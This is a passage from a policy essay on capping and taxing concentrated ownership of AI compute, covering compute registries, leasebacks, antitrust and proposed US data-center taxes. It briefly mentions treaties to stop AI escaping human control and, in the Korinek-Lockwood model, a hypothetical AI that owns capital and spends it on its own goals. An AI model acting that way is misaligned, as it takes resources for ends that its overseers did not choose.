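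Finally, owners depend on others to enforce their property rights. If a company ignored its shareholders, they could go to court, and a court's order has force because police will carry it out. If the police were AI systems that obeyed one person, shareholders would keep their property only as long as that person allowed it.

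## Capping how much compute one owner may hold

A cap on compute holdings would limit how much AI labor any single owner could command, so anyone who wanted to put a large part of the world's AI labor to one purpose would first have to persuade several owners. Strikes would stay weak, because the cap would not make human work scarce again.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What the regulator measures | Who counts as one owner | What happens to the excess |
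|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per owner | That owner's chips | A company and everything it controls | The owner sells it |
| Share per owner | That owner's chips and everyone else's | A company and everything it controls | The owner sells it, or stops buying until the total catches up |
| Total compute | All chips, or all the operations they perform | Irrelevant, unless each holder's permits have a limit | Nobody may build or run it without a permit |
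| Separation of chips from models | Lines of business, not quantities | A company, its parent and its large shareholders | The company sells one of the two businesses |

A limit on the amount of compute is the easiest to check, because the regulator needs only one company's records. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes hardware caps, which limit the combined speed of a developer's chips, from FLOP caps, which limit the number of operations it performs in a given period. A chip that is idle half the time counts fully toward a hardware cap but only half as much toward a FLOP cap. Hardware seems the better measure of potential power, since an owner could switch on idle chips in a crisis.

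A cap set at a fixed amount of compute soon becomes very strict. If the world's compute keeps doubling every nine months, the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 will become 320 million in three years. A cap of 2 million per owner would then require that compute to be split among at least 160 owners. Lawmakers would have to keep raising the cap, and lobbyists would get another chance to influence it each time.

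A limit set as a share of all compute rises as the total grows, but it requires knowing what everyone else owns, and it changes with which chips are counted. Ten percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 was 2 million H100-equivalents, while 10 percent of those in operation was 1.6 million or 1.2 million, depending on how long installation takes. The limit could also stall growth. If ten companies each held exactly 10 percent of 20 million, the first to add 200,000 would reach 10.9 percent and break the law, so each would wait for the others. Measuring shares once a year and giving companies time to get back under the limit would mostly solve this.

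A percentage limit keeps any one owner from having far more compute than the others, but it doesn't cap the size of an owner's AI workforce. If replacing a worker takes 10^16 operations per second, 2 million H100-equivalents can do the work of about 400,000 people. Under a 10 percent limit, the largest AI workforce one owner could have would grow to the equivalent of more than 6 million people in three years, which might be enough to staff an army. Only a fixed limit prevents that, but it would need constant revision.

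A limit on total compute does little to spread it among more owners. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes one to cut emissions and help academics and smaller companies. In a cap-and-trade system, the government issues a fixed number of permits, and companies can sell the ones they don't need. Efficient small companies could earn money this way, but the richest company could buy up the permits. A fixed total also makes the shortage of compute permanent, which would let existing owners keep earning rent.

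Separation has the most political support. On October 1, 2026, Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, under which a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) compares this to the separation of commercial from investment banking after the 1929 crash. Jayapal confirmed that Amazon's cloud business would have to pick one side and sell the other. The framework also bans shared directors, cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundles, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework is not yet a bill and doesn't define "AI company".

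Amazon could obey such a law by selling its models and keeping every chip. Separation would also barely affect OpenAI, which rents nearly all its compute. But it would force two companies to cooperate before anyone could use both a huge fleet of chips and the best models, and either could refuse, at least once their contract ran out.

### A 10 percent cap at the end of 2025

The round holdings that fit Epoch AI's estimates put four companies over a limit of 2 million H100-equivalents.

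| Holding (millions) | Share (percent) | Excess (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.25 | 11.25 | 0.25 |
| **13.25** | **66.25** | **5.25** |

The four would have to shed about 26 percent of the world's compute. The concentration index for owners would fall from around 1,300 to roughly 500 if many small companies bought the excess. The index could not exceed 1,000 no matter who bought the excess, because that is the score of ten owners with 10 percent each.

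Other companies could take the chips without exceeding the cap. The fifth hyperscaler has room for another 1 million H100-equivalents, CoreWeave for about 1.15 million and SpaceXAI for about 1.45 million. Either OpenAI or Anthropic, which own few chips, could take all of the remaining 1.65 million or so. The cap would then have moved hardware to a company that already directs a lot of AI labor.

Paying for the chips would be harder. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an H100 at $40,000. At that price the excess would cost $210 billion new, though used chips would fetch much less in a forced sale. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts spending by America's biggest technology companies at some $670 billion this year, but those companies are mostly the sellers. Among the other possible buyers,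 CoreWeave already loses money after paying interest, and pension funds and governments could afford the chips but would have to hire someone to run them. Most of Google's fleet consists of TPUs, so about 2 million of the 3 million H100-equivalents it sold would have to be TPUs, and their new owners would still depend on Google for software and repairs.

A gentler rule would let the four keep what they have but stop them from buying more while they are over the limit. If other companies bought the chips the four no longer could, the world total would reach 50 million in about a year, and Google's 5 million would then be 10 percent. That seems much better than a fire sale, provided the other companies can find the money and electricity.

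### Leasing the chips back

Google could also sell 3 million H100-equivalents to a pension fund and lease them back for five years. The chips might be worthless after six years, so for most of their useful life Google would still decide what they ran, and the fund would be little more than a lender. The sale would make measured ownership less concentrated without changing who controls the AI labor.

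A cap meant to limit power therefore has to cover long leases. The law could count each chip toward the total of its owner and of any company with the right to use it for more than a year. The shares would then add up to more than 100 percent, but this is harmless because the limit applies to each company separately. The TPUs that Anthropic leases from Google, for example, would count toward both companies, because Anthropic decides what runs on them now and Google decides who gets them after the lease ends.

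Under this rule, OpenAI would have been close to the limit in December 2025. The 1.74 million H100-equivalents it used were 8.7 percent of all chips sold, but 10.9 percent of the 16 million probably in operation. Its compute has been growing faster than the world's, so the cap would soon stop it from renting more. Companies would presumably respond by signing 11-month contracts with an understanding that they would renew them, so the regulator would have to add up successive contracts between the same parties.

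### Finding the chips and their owners

Much of the thinking about enforcement goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and 16 others. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives four reasons why governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms: large clusters are hard to hide, a government can keep a physical object away from someone, chips are easy to count and compare, and very few companies can make them. Several of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and the summary calls it healthy to suspect them of bias toward AI developers.

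A chip registry would record each chip at the factory. Sellers would report every sale and resale, and owners would report chips they moved or scrapped. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* proposes combining such a registry with a way for chips to prove their location. For chips already in use, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests mandatory reports, checks on electricity consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

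Parts of this system already exist. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to check their customers' identities, make sure those customers do the same with their own customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory for performance testing.

A registry shows who holds title, but enforcing a cap also requires checking beneficial ownership, meaning who controls a company or profits from it. Suppose Google moved 3 million H100-equivalents into three new companies, kept 49 percent of each, and signed contracts reserving every chip for its own use. A test based on majority ownership would attribute none of these chips to Google, and counting in proportion to its stake would attribute only 1.47 million. Counting every stake in full would attribute all 3 million,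 but it would also treat an index fund with 8 percent of each hyperscaler as the owner of 71 percent of the world's compute.

The best test is probably control, meaning who can appoint the managers, decide what the chips run or block their sale. This test requires companies to disclose their contracts as well as their shareholders, and it leaves much to the regulator's judgment. Jayapal's outright ban on cross-equity stakes would be simpler to apply, but it would force Google and Amazon to give up their stakes in Anthropic even if those stakes were harmless.

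Companies can also get around some caps by splitting up the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) examines limits on how many chips can connect to one another and concludes that they will become less effective as developers learn to train models across separate sites. Such limits would do even less to restrict AI labor, because a thousand copies of a model can review a thousand contracts without sharing a building or exchanging any data. Only a cap that counts all the chips one company controls would cover this kind of work.

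### Safety caps and caps on concentration

Most published proposals to limit compute aim to prevent AI systems from escaping human control. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 operations and require approval for training runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI, so a single company could own every chip in the world without violating the treaty.

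Even the strictest-sounding proposal limits only unmonitored chips. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, on the reasoning that nobody knows how large a data center has to be before it becomes dangerous (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*). A company could own 5 million chips and still comply by admitting inspectors.

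*How to not build AGI*, in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two limits on each AI system. No more than 10^27 operations could go into a model's output, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so the second limit allows a system as fast as about 50,000 H100s. Google's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run a hundred such systems, each within that limit.

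Limits on training are especially poorly suited to AI labor, because models do their work when they run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that developers can also improve results by using more compute on each answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure. OpenAI's o3, for example, used up to 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model.

If alignment is easy, most of the case for these limits disappears. Scher and colleagues mention that a halt would also prevent mass unemployment and misuse, and that people who aren't worried about misalignment might support it for those reasons. But a halt would do this by preventing AGI from being built, not by deciding who may own the computers that run it.

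Few proposals would cap compute holdings to spread power, and nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a simple percentage limit. The closest is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from mid-2026 that recommends a "Plan A" for the United States and China. The plan is mainly meant to improve safety, but it is also meant to prevent one company or government from winning everything. All developers would face the same compute ceiling, and other countries would receive a share of compute for joining. Companies would have to publish their research, so that anyone with as much compute could build a comparable model.

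The plan predicts that by 2035 this would produce about ten companies with at least a quarter as much compute as the leader, in three to six countries. That would still allow considerable inequality. If the other nine had exactly a quarter each, the leader would hold 31 percent of the ten companies' compute, which is more than Google's current share of the world's compute.

### What a cap could cost, and whom it could help

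The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, notes that data centers have high initial costs and run most efficiently at scale. But a cap of 2 million H100-equivalents is nearly seven times the compute of Colossus 1, so a company could own several of the largest sites and stay under it. Big buyers would lose part of their discount on chips, but that discount is only 5 to 10 percent. The loss would be more serious if training the best models took more compute than any one company could legally control. Developers would then have to train them jointly, and the regulator would have to decide whether a joint project counts as one owner.

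Better algorithms would quickly undermine a cap set at a fixed amount of compute. A cap on each owner's share of the world's compute would hold up better, except when one company keeps its improvements secret. A company with 10 percent of the world's chips and software six times as efficient as everyone else's would control 40 percent of the world's AI labor. Plan A's requirement to publish research addresses this problem directly, but it would also remove some of the reward for doing the research.

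Critics of regulation often object that limits protect established companies from challengers. This is a strong objection to a limit on total compute, especially if existing owners get their permits free. A similar concern has come up in the debate over slowing AI down. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already made such an agreement illegally, possibly harming paying subscribers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

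A cap on each owner restrains the largest companies and leaves small ones free to grow. It protects incumbents only near the limit, where several companies with 10 percent of compute each would know that nobody could overtake them. Licensing is a bigger barrier to new companies. Jayapal's framework would require Congress to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, which would be much easier for a company with many lobbyists than for a newcomer.

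The head of a government could abuse controls on chips. This is a greater danger than the surveillance state that some critics of chip regulation warn about, because a rule about $40,000 chips would not require officials to search people's laptops. Heim and colleagues warn that centralizing control over compute could invite abuse by officials and capture of the regulator by companies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the features that make compute easy to regulate, such as the ease of denying it to others, also make it a means of state and corporate control.

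Under Plan A, for example, chips would eventually contain software that let either the American or the Chinese government halt their work at any time. Astral Codex Ten defends the plan but raises the concern that a less idealistic government would adopt the plan's ban on new open-weight models but not its requirement to publish research. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors conceded that the two governments could start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether any rival plan was less vulnerable to this.

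A cap on concentration does not need most of these controls. The regulator has to know who controls how many chips, but not what the chips are computing. It can order a sale through the courts, so it does not need the ability to switch chips off. Heim and colleagues recommend judicial review, public reports, protection for whistleblowers and an exemption for small-scale computing. The cap should also apply to the government's own chips. Otherwise the state, which already controls the army, could become the one owner with no limit.

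### Antitrust and easier entry

Existing competition law is a less direct way to limit how much compute one owner holds. It can block a merger between the two largest owners, but the hyperscalers built their fleets by buying chips rather than through mergers, and the law generally punishes abuse of a dominant position, not size itself. Even proven abuse may not lead to a breakup. Two federal judges found that Google was an illegal monopolist, one in online search and the other in advertising technology, and neither broke it up (Hendrix, 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*).

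Enforcement after the fact is also slow. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that it can't keep up with technology markets. At its recent pace, the world's compute would grow about 40-fold during a four-year case, so the chips at issue at the start would hardly matter by the end.

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are nevertheless investigating the risk of monopoly in parts of the AI supply chain (Bologa 2026, *AI Antitrust*). Britain's competition authority found that competition in cloud computing was not working well, and Amazon and Microsoft face further investigation in Britain (DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*).

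Some reformers would rather set rules in advance. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have two-thirds of the $600 billion cloud market, and that customers can move data into a cloud for free but may pay thousands of dollars to move it out. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) proposes separation, easier transfer of data between clouds, and neutrality, which would keep a cloud company from favoring its own businesses over its customers'. Neutrality addresses a kind of power that a cap does not, because during a shortage even an owner with 5 percent of the world's chips can ruin a tenant by refusing to renew its lease.

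Separation can weaken competition in a way that neutrality does not. Chilson (2025), in testimony to Congress, warned against analyzing chips, clouds and models as separate markets, because companies in one often become challengers in another. Google's own AI work was the first large customer for its TPUs, which are the main alternative to Nvidia's chips. Strict separation might have prevented that arrangement.

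Governments could also make it easier for new owners to enter the market, for example by speeding up permits and grid connections. This needs no registry and gives officials no control over anyone's chips. But hyperscalers would use the faster permits too, and CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* expects the industry to become less competitive over time because its economics favor established companies. Easier entry would reduce the hyperscalers' share only if newcomers grew faster. A government could help them by reserving part of each year's new grid connections for companies below a certain size, which would act as a mild cap on larger ones.

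## Taxing compute

A tax on compute would make large fleets of chips more expensive without making them illegal. Unlike a cap, it could also fund support for people whose work no longer earns them much. These aims are separate, and a tax that raises a lot of money may still leave the same companies in control of the same AI labor.

### What a tax could fall on

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sorts the options by who pays, from data center operators and chip importers to employers who lay people off. Five of the tax targets directly involve compute and the work it does.

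| What the government taxes | Who pays first | How companies could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | The owner | Sell chips to an exempt company and lease them back |
| Computation run | Whoever operates the chips | Use software that needs fewer operations |
| Data center revenue | The data center's operator | Buy chips for their own use instead of renting them |
| Data center electricity | The operator | Use more efficient chips |
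| Tokens sold | The company selling access to the model | Run an open-weight model on their own machines |

Taxes on sales miss the AI work a company does for itself, and this gap matters for power. When Google runs its own models on its own chips for internal work, it sells nothing, so neither a revenue tax nor a token tax applies unless the law assigns a price to that use. A company that kept a million AI workers for itself would therefore pay less tax than one that rented them out to a million customers.

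The amount a compute tax collects also depends on the unit taxed. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, imagine that better software halves the operations needed to write the code for a website. A tax per operation would then collect half as much on a website of the same value, while a tax per token would collect the same amount. But tokens are an awkward unit because two models can divide the same sentence into different numbers of them, the number depends on the language, and some models produce reasoning tokens that customers never see. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, raised a similar problem when he asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

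Irwin and colleagues would charge a percentage of the customer's bill, so a 10 percent tax on $1 of tokens would be 10 cents. They still worry that developers would misreport their token counts, and propose that cloud companies check them. If the counts looked wrong, the developer would pay a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They concede that nobody yet knows how to check token counts reliably from outside. But ordinary invoices might provide most of the evidence needed to check a tax on the bill, because the customer has a record of what it paid.

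### Who bears the cost

The company that pays a tax on compute may not be the one that bears its cost. The GB300 chip discussed earlier cost $79,000 installed and broke even at a rental price of $3.05 an hour. A yearly tax of 4 percent of the installed cost would be $3,160, or about 42 cents per hour of use.

In a chip shortage, the owner bears the tax. Customers already pay as much as they are willing to, and the tax doesn't change the number of chips, so the owner can't raise the price. At $10.85 an hour, the chip's yearly rent would fall from $58,100 to about $54,900, and the chip would still be worth owning.

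Once supply catches up, users bear the tax. Nobody would build another data center until the price of compute reached $3.47 an hour, because below that an investor would earn more elsewhere. A law firm that uses AI to review contracts would pay more, and its clients probably would too. Chipmakers might also bear some of the tax, since buyers who expect to pay it will offer less for each chip, and Nvidia may have room to cut its prices.

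A long contract can leave the cloud company bearing the tax. A company that had agreed to rent out the chip for $3.40 an hour expected a return of about 15 percent. If the contract didn't let it pass on the tax, its return would drop to about 9 percent, roughly the interest rate CoreWeave pays its lenders.

### Why Korinek and Lockwood would start with consumption

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the most developed argument for not taxing compute at first. (Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as disclosed in their *Future tax policy*.) They distinguish two stages. In the first, people earn a shrinking share of the economy's income but still consume most of what it produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that never lead to human consumption.

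The trouble in the first stage is that wage taxes stop working. The most they can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much people cut their working hours when they keep less of their pay. Workers receive only 1 − α of output, and the government can't take all of that, because people work less as the tax rate rises. Korinek and Lockwood don't choose a value for ε. If ε is 0.5, losing 10 percent of take-home pay makes people work about 5 percent less.

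With that value, if capital received a third of income, wage taxes could raise at most 50 percent of output, at a tax rate of 75 percent. If capital received 90 percent, they could raise at most 9.5 percent of output, even at a rate of 95 percent. American governments collect about 25 percent of output in taxes of all kinds. Wage taxes alone could no longer raise that much once capital's share passed about 71 percent. The economy might be far larger by then, so a small share of output could still be a lot of money, but many more people would need support.

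Korinek and Lockwood would replace wage taxes mainly with taxes on consumption. A constant 25 percent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, because $100 of either then buys only $80 worth of goods. The tax takes a share of any fortune that is spent, but it doesn't make investing less attractive than spending. It would need a rate of about 38 percent to raise as much revenue as the United States now collects from all its taxes.

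A tax on compute that companies use in production can push them toward more expensive methods. Suppose a job costs $100 with compute and $105 with people. A 10 percent compute tax raises the cost of using compute to $110, so the company hires people and the job uses $5 more in resources than necessary. A tax on the finished product doesn't change which method is cheaper. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore apply token taxes only when consumers buy AI services, and exempt businesses.

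They allow exceptions. High consumption taxes are costly to administer and encourage people to evade them or to do more untaxed work at home instead of buying goods and services. If these problems limit how high the taxes can go, a government may also have to tax ordinary returns on capital. They would also tax rents heavily at both stages, including any monopoly profits of chipmakers, because an owner who earns more than a normal return will invest anyway.

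This is a persuasive plan for raising money, but it would do little to limit owners' power. An owner who lives modestly and reinvests everything would pay very little consumption tax, however many AI workers he commanded. If his company assigned 10,000 of them to lobbying, they would be exempt as a business use. Korinek and Lockwood say they are studying how to raise revenue, not how to change what companies do.

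### A tax for a later economy

For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital and spends some of it on its own goals. The government taxes what is left and gives the money to people, who have no other income. A higher tax gives people more this year but leaves less capital to grow.

Let K₀ be the capital at the start, and G the factor by which it grows each year after the AI's own spending but before tax. If the tax rate is τ, people receive the following amount in year t:

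c = τGK₀ × [(1 − τ)G]^t

Korinek and Lockwood assume that people value a benefit next year at β times the same benefit today. They also assume that doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, whatever the starting level, which means measuring well-being by the logarithm of consumption. Added up over all years, the part of well-being that depends on the tax is

ln(τ)/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

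The first term rises with the tax because people get a larger share every year. The second falls because capital grows more slowly. At the best rate, a small change in the tax makes the gain and the loss equal:

1/τ = β / [(1 − β)(1 − τ)]

This simplifies to τ = 1 − β, so the best tax rate does not depend on the economy's growth rate. If people discount the future by about 4 percent a year, β is 0.96 and the best tax rate is 4 percent.

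A 4 percent tax is heavier than it sounds because it applies to the capital itself as well as the year's gain. If $100 of capital grows to $120, the tax is $4.80, or 24 percent of the $20 gain. In a variant where people care more about steady consumption, the tax rate with the same growth is about 11 percent, which takes more than 60 percent of the gain.

An AI pursuing its own goals doesn't fit the assumption of easy alignment. But Korinek and Lockwood mention another way to reach the second stage, in which a few people own the AI industry, already consume as much as they want, and reinvest the rest. Obedient AI would make that easier. Their argument for taxing compute would then apply once the owners stopped spending most of their income, which could happen while many others still had jobs.

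### Arguments for taxing AI sooner

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that the right time to tax AI depends on the pay gap between office workers and manual workers. In its model, the government wants to redistribute from the better-paid group to the other, but if it takes too much, the better-paid will work less and settle for the same income as the rest. A smaller pay gap eases this problem. While office workers earn more, AI narrows the gap by doing their kind of work, so the government should subsidize it. Once AI has pushed their pay down so far that they start to consider manual jobs, more AI widens the gap, and the government should tax AI and subsidize ordinary machines. A universal income doesn't change this result.

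Payroll data so far show little change in base pay, so most office workers have probably not reached that point. The model also has no separate class of owners, so it can help a government decide when to tax AI for fairness among workers, but not when to tax it to limit chip owners' power.

Irwin and colleagues would tax AI work so that the tax system stops favoring it over human work. Suppose a company pays $110 to have a person do a job, of which the worker keeps $90 and the government takes $20. If compute could do the job for $100, the company would choose compute, even though the worker would have been cheaper without the tax.

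Their own design undoes much of this, because they follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business use. A bank that replaced its customer service staff with AI would pay no token tax, while a person asking a chatbot for recipes would pay it. Removing the exemption would make the tax fit its purpose better but bring back the waste that Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid. An ordinary value-added tax on what the bank sells would at least cover the value of its AI labor, and many countries already have one.

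One advantage of the tax is that countries without AI companies, such as Greece or Argentina, could collect it whenever someone there bought tokens, even if the data center was in Texas.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to lose its effect. They divide the income from AI between software and the hardware it runs on. In the short run, taxing software may reduce inequality more than taxing hardware, because software ownership is more concentrated. But once AI can do all essential work, they expect software to be abundant and hardware scarce. Nearly all the income would then go to compute, robots and other physical capital, and a tax on software income would collect almost nothing.

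This result applies less to the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. The price of a token covers chip time as well as the model, so a percentage tax on the whole bill would still raise money even if the model were free.

The economist Simon Johnson favors taxing compute for a different purpose, to slow automation down. The Cato Institute (2026) quotes him as calling such a tax "a sensible policy lever" for this. Korinek and Suh's simulations give the aim some support, because wages held up better when automation arrived slowly. Korinek and Lockwood cite work showing that a tax on technology that replaces workers can help if it leads companies to develop tools for workers instead, though this stops helping once labor has lost most of its value.

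A modest tax would delay automation only briefly. If users bore all of a 10 percent compute tax, AI work would cost 10 percent more. Better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. If that rate holds for running models as well as training them, the savings would cancel the tax in about a month. Delaying automation by a year would take a tax of 200 percent, and delaying it by two years would take 800 percent.

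### The American proposals of 2026

Several members of Congress proposed taxes on AI in 2026, and President Trump said that AI firms should "give something back to the public." Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

Senator Ron Wyden, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the most detailed plan on August 6 (Nextgov, *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers*, 2026). Its centerpiece is the "Data Center Public Investment excise tax", a tax on data center operators' gross revenue at an unspecified rate in the "low single digits" (EY, 2026). The tax would exempt companies' internal IT departments, "internet infrastructure", small data centers, and data centers from before 2024 that don't belong to the largest companies (Lautz, DiSalvo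 and Watson, *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*). Large users of data centers would owe a minimum tax, to stop them from avoiding the main one. The plan was still a white paper, with draft legislation due in the fall. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) welcomed it.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed taxing tokens or AI revenue at a rate that rises with unemployment. By late August, Bill Gates had joined the debate over how to tax AI, according to MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026).

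Linking the tax rate to unemployment would keep the tax low if AI created as many jobs as it destroyed. But the unemployment rate excludes people who find other work or stop looking, as the young people whom AI seems to have harmed so far often did. An ordinary recession would also raise the tax, just when companies could least afford it. And no company could lower its own rate by keeping its workers, because one company has almost no effect on national unemployment.

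In a Time op-ed, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, along with a wealth tax and a higher minimum tax on corporations (CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*). She called the energy tax "reasonable" without giving a rate, but the largest operators would pay the most (Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*).

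Electricity is easy to measure because every data center already has a meter. But a tax on it would have to be high to matter. A tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise the price of power from 8 cents to 13, but would add only about $900, or 4 percent, to the yearly cost of buying and running a GB300 chip.

### What 3 percent of revenue means

A company owes a tax on revenue whether or not it makes a profit, so even a low rate can take a large part of any profit. The table applies a 3 percent revenue tax to three cloud businesses, using the margins reported earlier, and to two hypothetical businesses.

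| Operating profit per $100 of revenue | Profit left after a $3 tax | Share of profit taken (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| $39.30 (Amazon's cloud business) | $36.30 | 7.6 |
| $35.50 (Google's cloud business) | $32.50 | 8.5 |
| $8.00 | $5.00 | 37.5 |
| $3.00 | $0 | 100 |
| −$1.90 (CoreWeave) | −$4.90 | No profit to take |

Lautz and colleagues make the same point with a 4 percent tax, which can take 40 percent or 200 percent of a company's net income. Michel (2026) raises the objection in the title of *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*. CoreWeave would have owed about $77 million for a quarter in which it lost $49 million before interest.

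The Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper by Wyden's staff predicts that the tax "will fall most heavily on the major hyperscalers". This is almost certainly right in dollars, but the tax would take the largest share of profit from their smaller competitors. The exemption for small data centers wouldn't help a company of CoreWeave's size.

The alarming percentages assume that companies can't raise their prices. If every operator raised prices by 3.1 percent and kept its customers, profits would hardly change. But a company partway through a five-year contract may not be able to raise its prices, and in a shortage customers may already be paying all they can. Amazon could also keep its prices unchanged and accept a slightly lower profit, leaving competitors with thin margins to lose either money or customers.

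The tax could apply twice to the same computing power. Suppose CoreWeave rents chips to Microsoft for $100, and Microsoft rents them to a customer for $120. If the tax covered both sales, CoreWeave would owe $3 and Microsoft $3.60, a total of $6.60, or 5.5 percent of the final price. Google would owe $3.60 if it sold the same service from its own chips, and perhaps nothing if it used the chips itself. A revenue tax gives companies a reason to own everything from the chips to the model. Wyden's minimum tax on large users might remove that advantage. Lautz and colleagues object that this minimum tax is complicated and could reach almost anyone with an elaborate financial arrangement with a data center, but without something like it the revenue tax would encourage concentration.

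### Taxing profits instead

Many of the critics would rather tax profits than AI itself. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* found tax neutrality to be a common theme among experts across the political spectrum. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers started arguing about which tax to use before deciding what it was for. Writing for the Tax Policy Center, they prefer stronger taxes on capital income in general, such as higher corporate and capital gains rates, according to a summary in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI tax debate misses*.

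In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht separates taxes on the stock of chips from taxes on their use, and compares the damage from a compute tax to that from tariffs. According to TaxProf Blog, he accepts that the usual economic advice might change if robots took over completely, but thinks it holds until then. His case is therefore strongest for today's economy and weaker for one in which AI has replaced labor, where the argument about compute and power applies.

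In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ostertag (2026) argues that automation lowers prices, lower prices increase spending, and more spending creates jobs. She would fund training and unemployment insurance rather than slow AI down. Earlier machines led to more work for people because people could do the new jobs. If AI can do those too, people need income more than training. Her other main objection is that a compute tax would drive investment abroad, which depends on what other countries do.

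The Cato Institute disputes the debate's premises that labor's share of income has been falling and that the tax system favors capital. Ramzanali gives figures on the other side. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, but in 2025 Alphabet paid 7.9 percent, Meta 3.6 percent, Microsoft 2.4 percent and Amazon 1.4 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made no profit and so paid no federal corporate income tax.

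The low rates are partly due to full expensing, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of a machine in the year it buys it. Full expensing can turn the corporate tax into a tax on rent alone. Suppose a profitable company buys $100 of chips when the normal return is 10 percent. At a 21 percent tax rate, expensing cuts its tax bill by $21, so it has invested $79 of its own money. If the chips bring in $110 a year later, the company pays $23.10 in tax and keeps $86.90, a 10 percent return on its $79. The government has earned the same 10 percent on its $21, so the company has paid no tax on its normal return. If the chips bring in $150 instead, the tax is $31.50. The extra $8.40 is 21 percent of the $40 that the chips earned above a normal return.

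The American system spoils this by also letting companies deduct loan interest, which can turn the tax into a subsidy for investments made with borrowed money. Korinek and Lockwood describe a better version that keeps the full deduction for machines and drops the one for interest. Its main difficulty is that a company with no profits can't use its deductions right away, so the government would have to refund them.

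Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, introduced on July 21, would instead end full expensing for AI data centers unless they met strict environmental standards. Wyden's plan would also end it for new data centers. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, including $6.9 billion in 2027. By 2034 it would be reducing tax revenue, because companies would still take their deductions, but later. For the same reason, companies will eventually pay some of the tax that Ramzanali counts as missing.

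Even so, ending full expensing could slow the largest owners more than others. Amazon has large profits, so it can deduct the full cost of a new data center immediately. A company that is losing money has to save its deductions for later, so it would lose less if full expensing ended.

### Would a tax spread compute more widely?

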